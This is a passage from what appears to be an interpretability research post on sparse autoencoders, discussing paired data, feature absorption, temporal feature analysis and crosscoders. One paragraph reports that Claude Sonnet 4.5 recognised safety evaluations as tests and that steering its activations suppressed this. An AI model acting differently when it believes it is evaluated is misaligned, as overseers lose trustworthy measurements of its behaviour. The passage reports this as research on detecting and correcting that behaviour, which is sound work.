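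Pairs could also prevent absorption, which more unpaired data cannot do. Suppose again that an animal other than a dog has the activation $e_1$ and a dog has $e_1+e_2$. The difference between them is $e_2$, which the true dictionary represents with one latent of strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 1. The wrong dictionary, which contains $e_1$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$, needs strengths of $-1$ and $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 2.4, so the sparsity penalty now favours the true dictionary.

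This result depends on the choice of pairs. If the pairs compared dogs with inputs that contain no animal, the difference would be $e_1+e_2$, and the wrong dictionary would again be sparser, at 1.4 against 2. In real text, a pair that differs in one word may also differ in many features, because changing "cat" to "dog" may alter what the model predicts next, how common the phrase is and much else.

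If people choose the pairs, it is unclear what an SAE adds. Someone who can write prompts that differ only in a known concept can subtract one prompt's activations from the other's and use the difference directly. Nanda's main example of useful interpretability does this. Without using a dictionary, Anthropic researchers took the difference between activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting that difference from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to stop the model from treating safety evaluations as tests.

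Pairs are more promising for SAEs when nobody knows which concepts differ. Temporal Feature Analysis, the method from *Priors in Time*, uses one natural source of such pairs, the order of tokens in a text. Locatello and colleagues note that researchers in nonlinear independent component analysis had already turned to data with a time order or known groups. Crosscoders, which agarriga describes as SAEs trained on several models at once, could provide another source, because they show how different models represent the same text. This resembles learning from several views of the same data, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists as one way to overcome the impossibility result.

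Despite these examples, SAE research as a whole hasn't yet moved away from unsupervised learning as disentanglement research did. Most new SAE designs still learn from single activations, and people add information only afterwards, when they use labels to choose latents or switch off those they recognise as unwanted. One reason may be that SAEs partly work without this information, so their developers have less need to give up on unsupervised learning. Another is that developers want to find concepts nobody has thought of, and handmade pairs mostly cover known ones.
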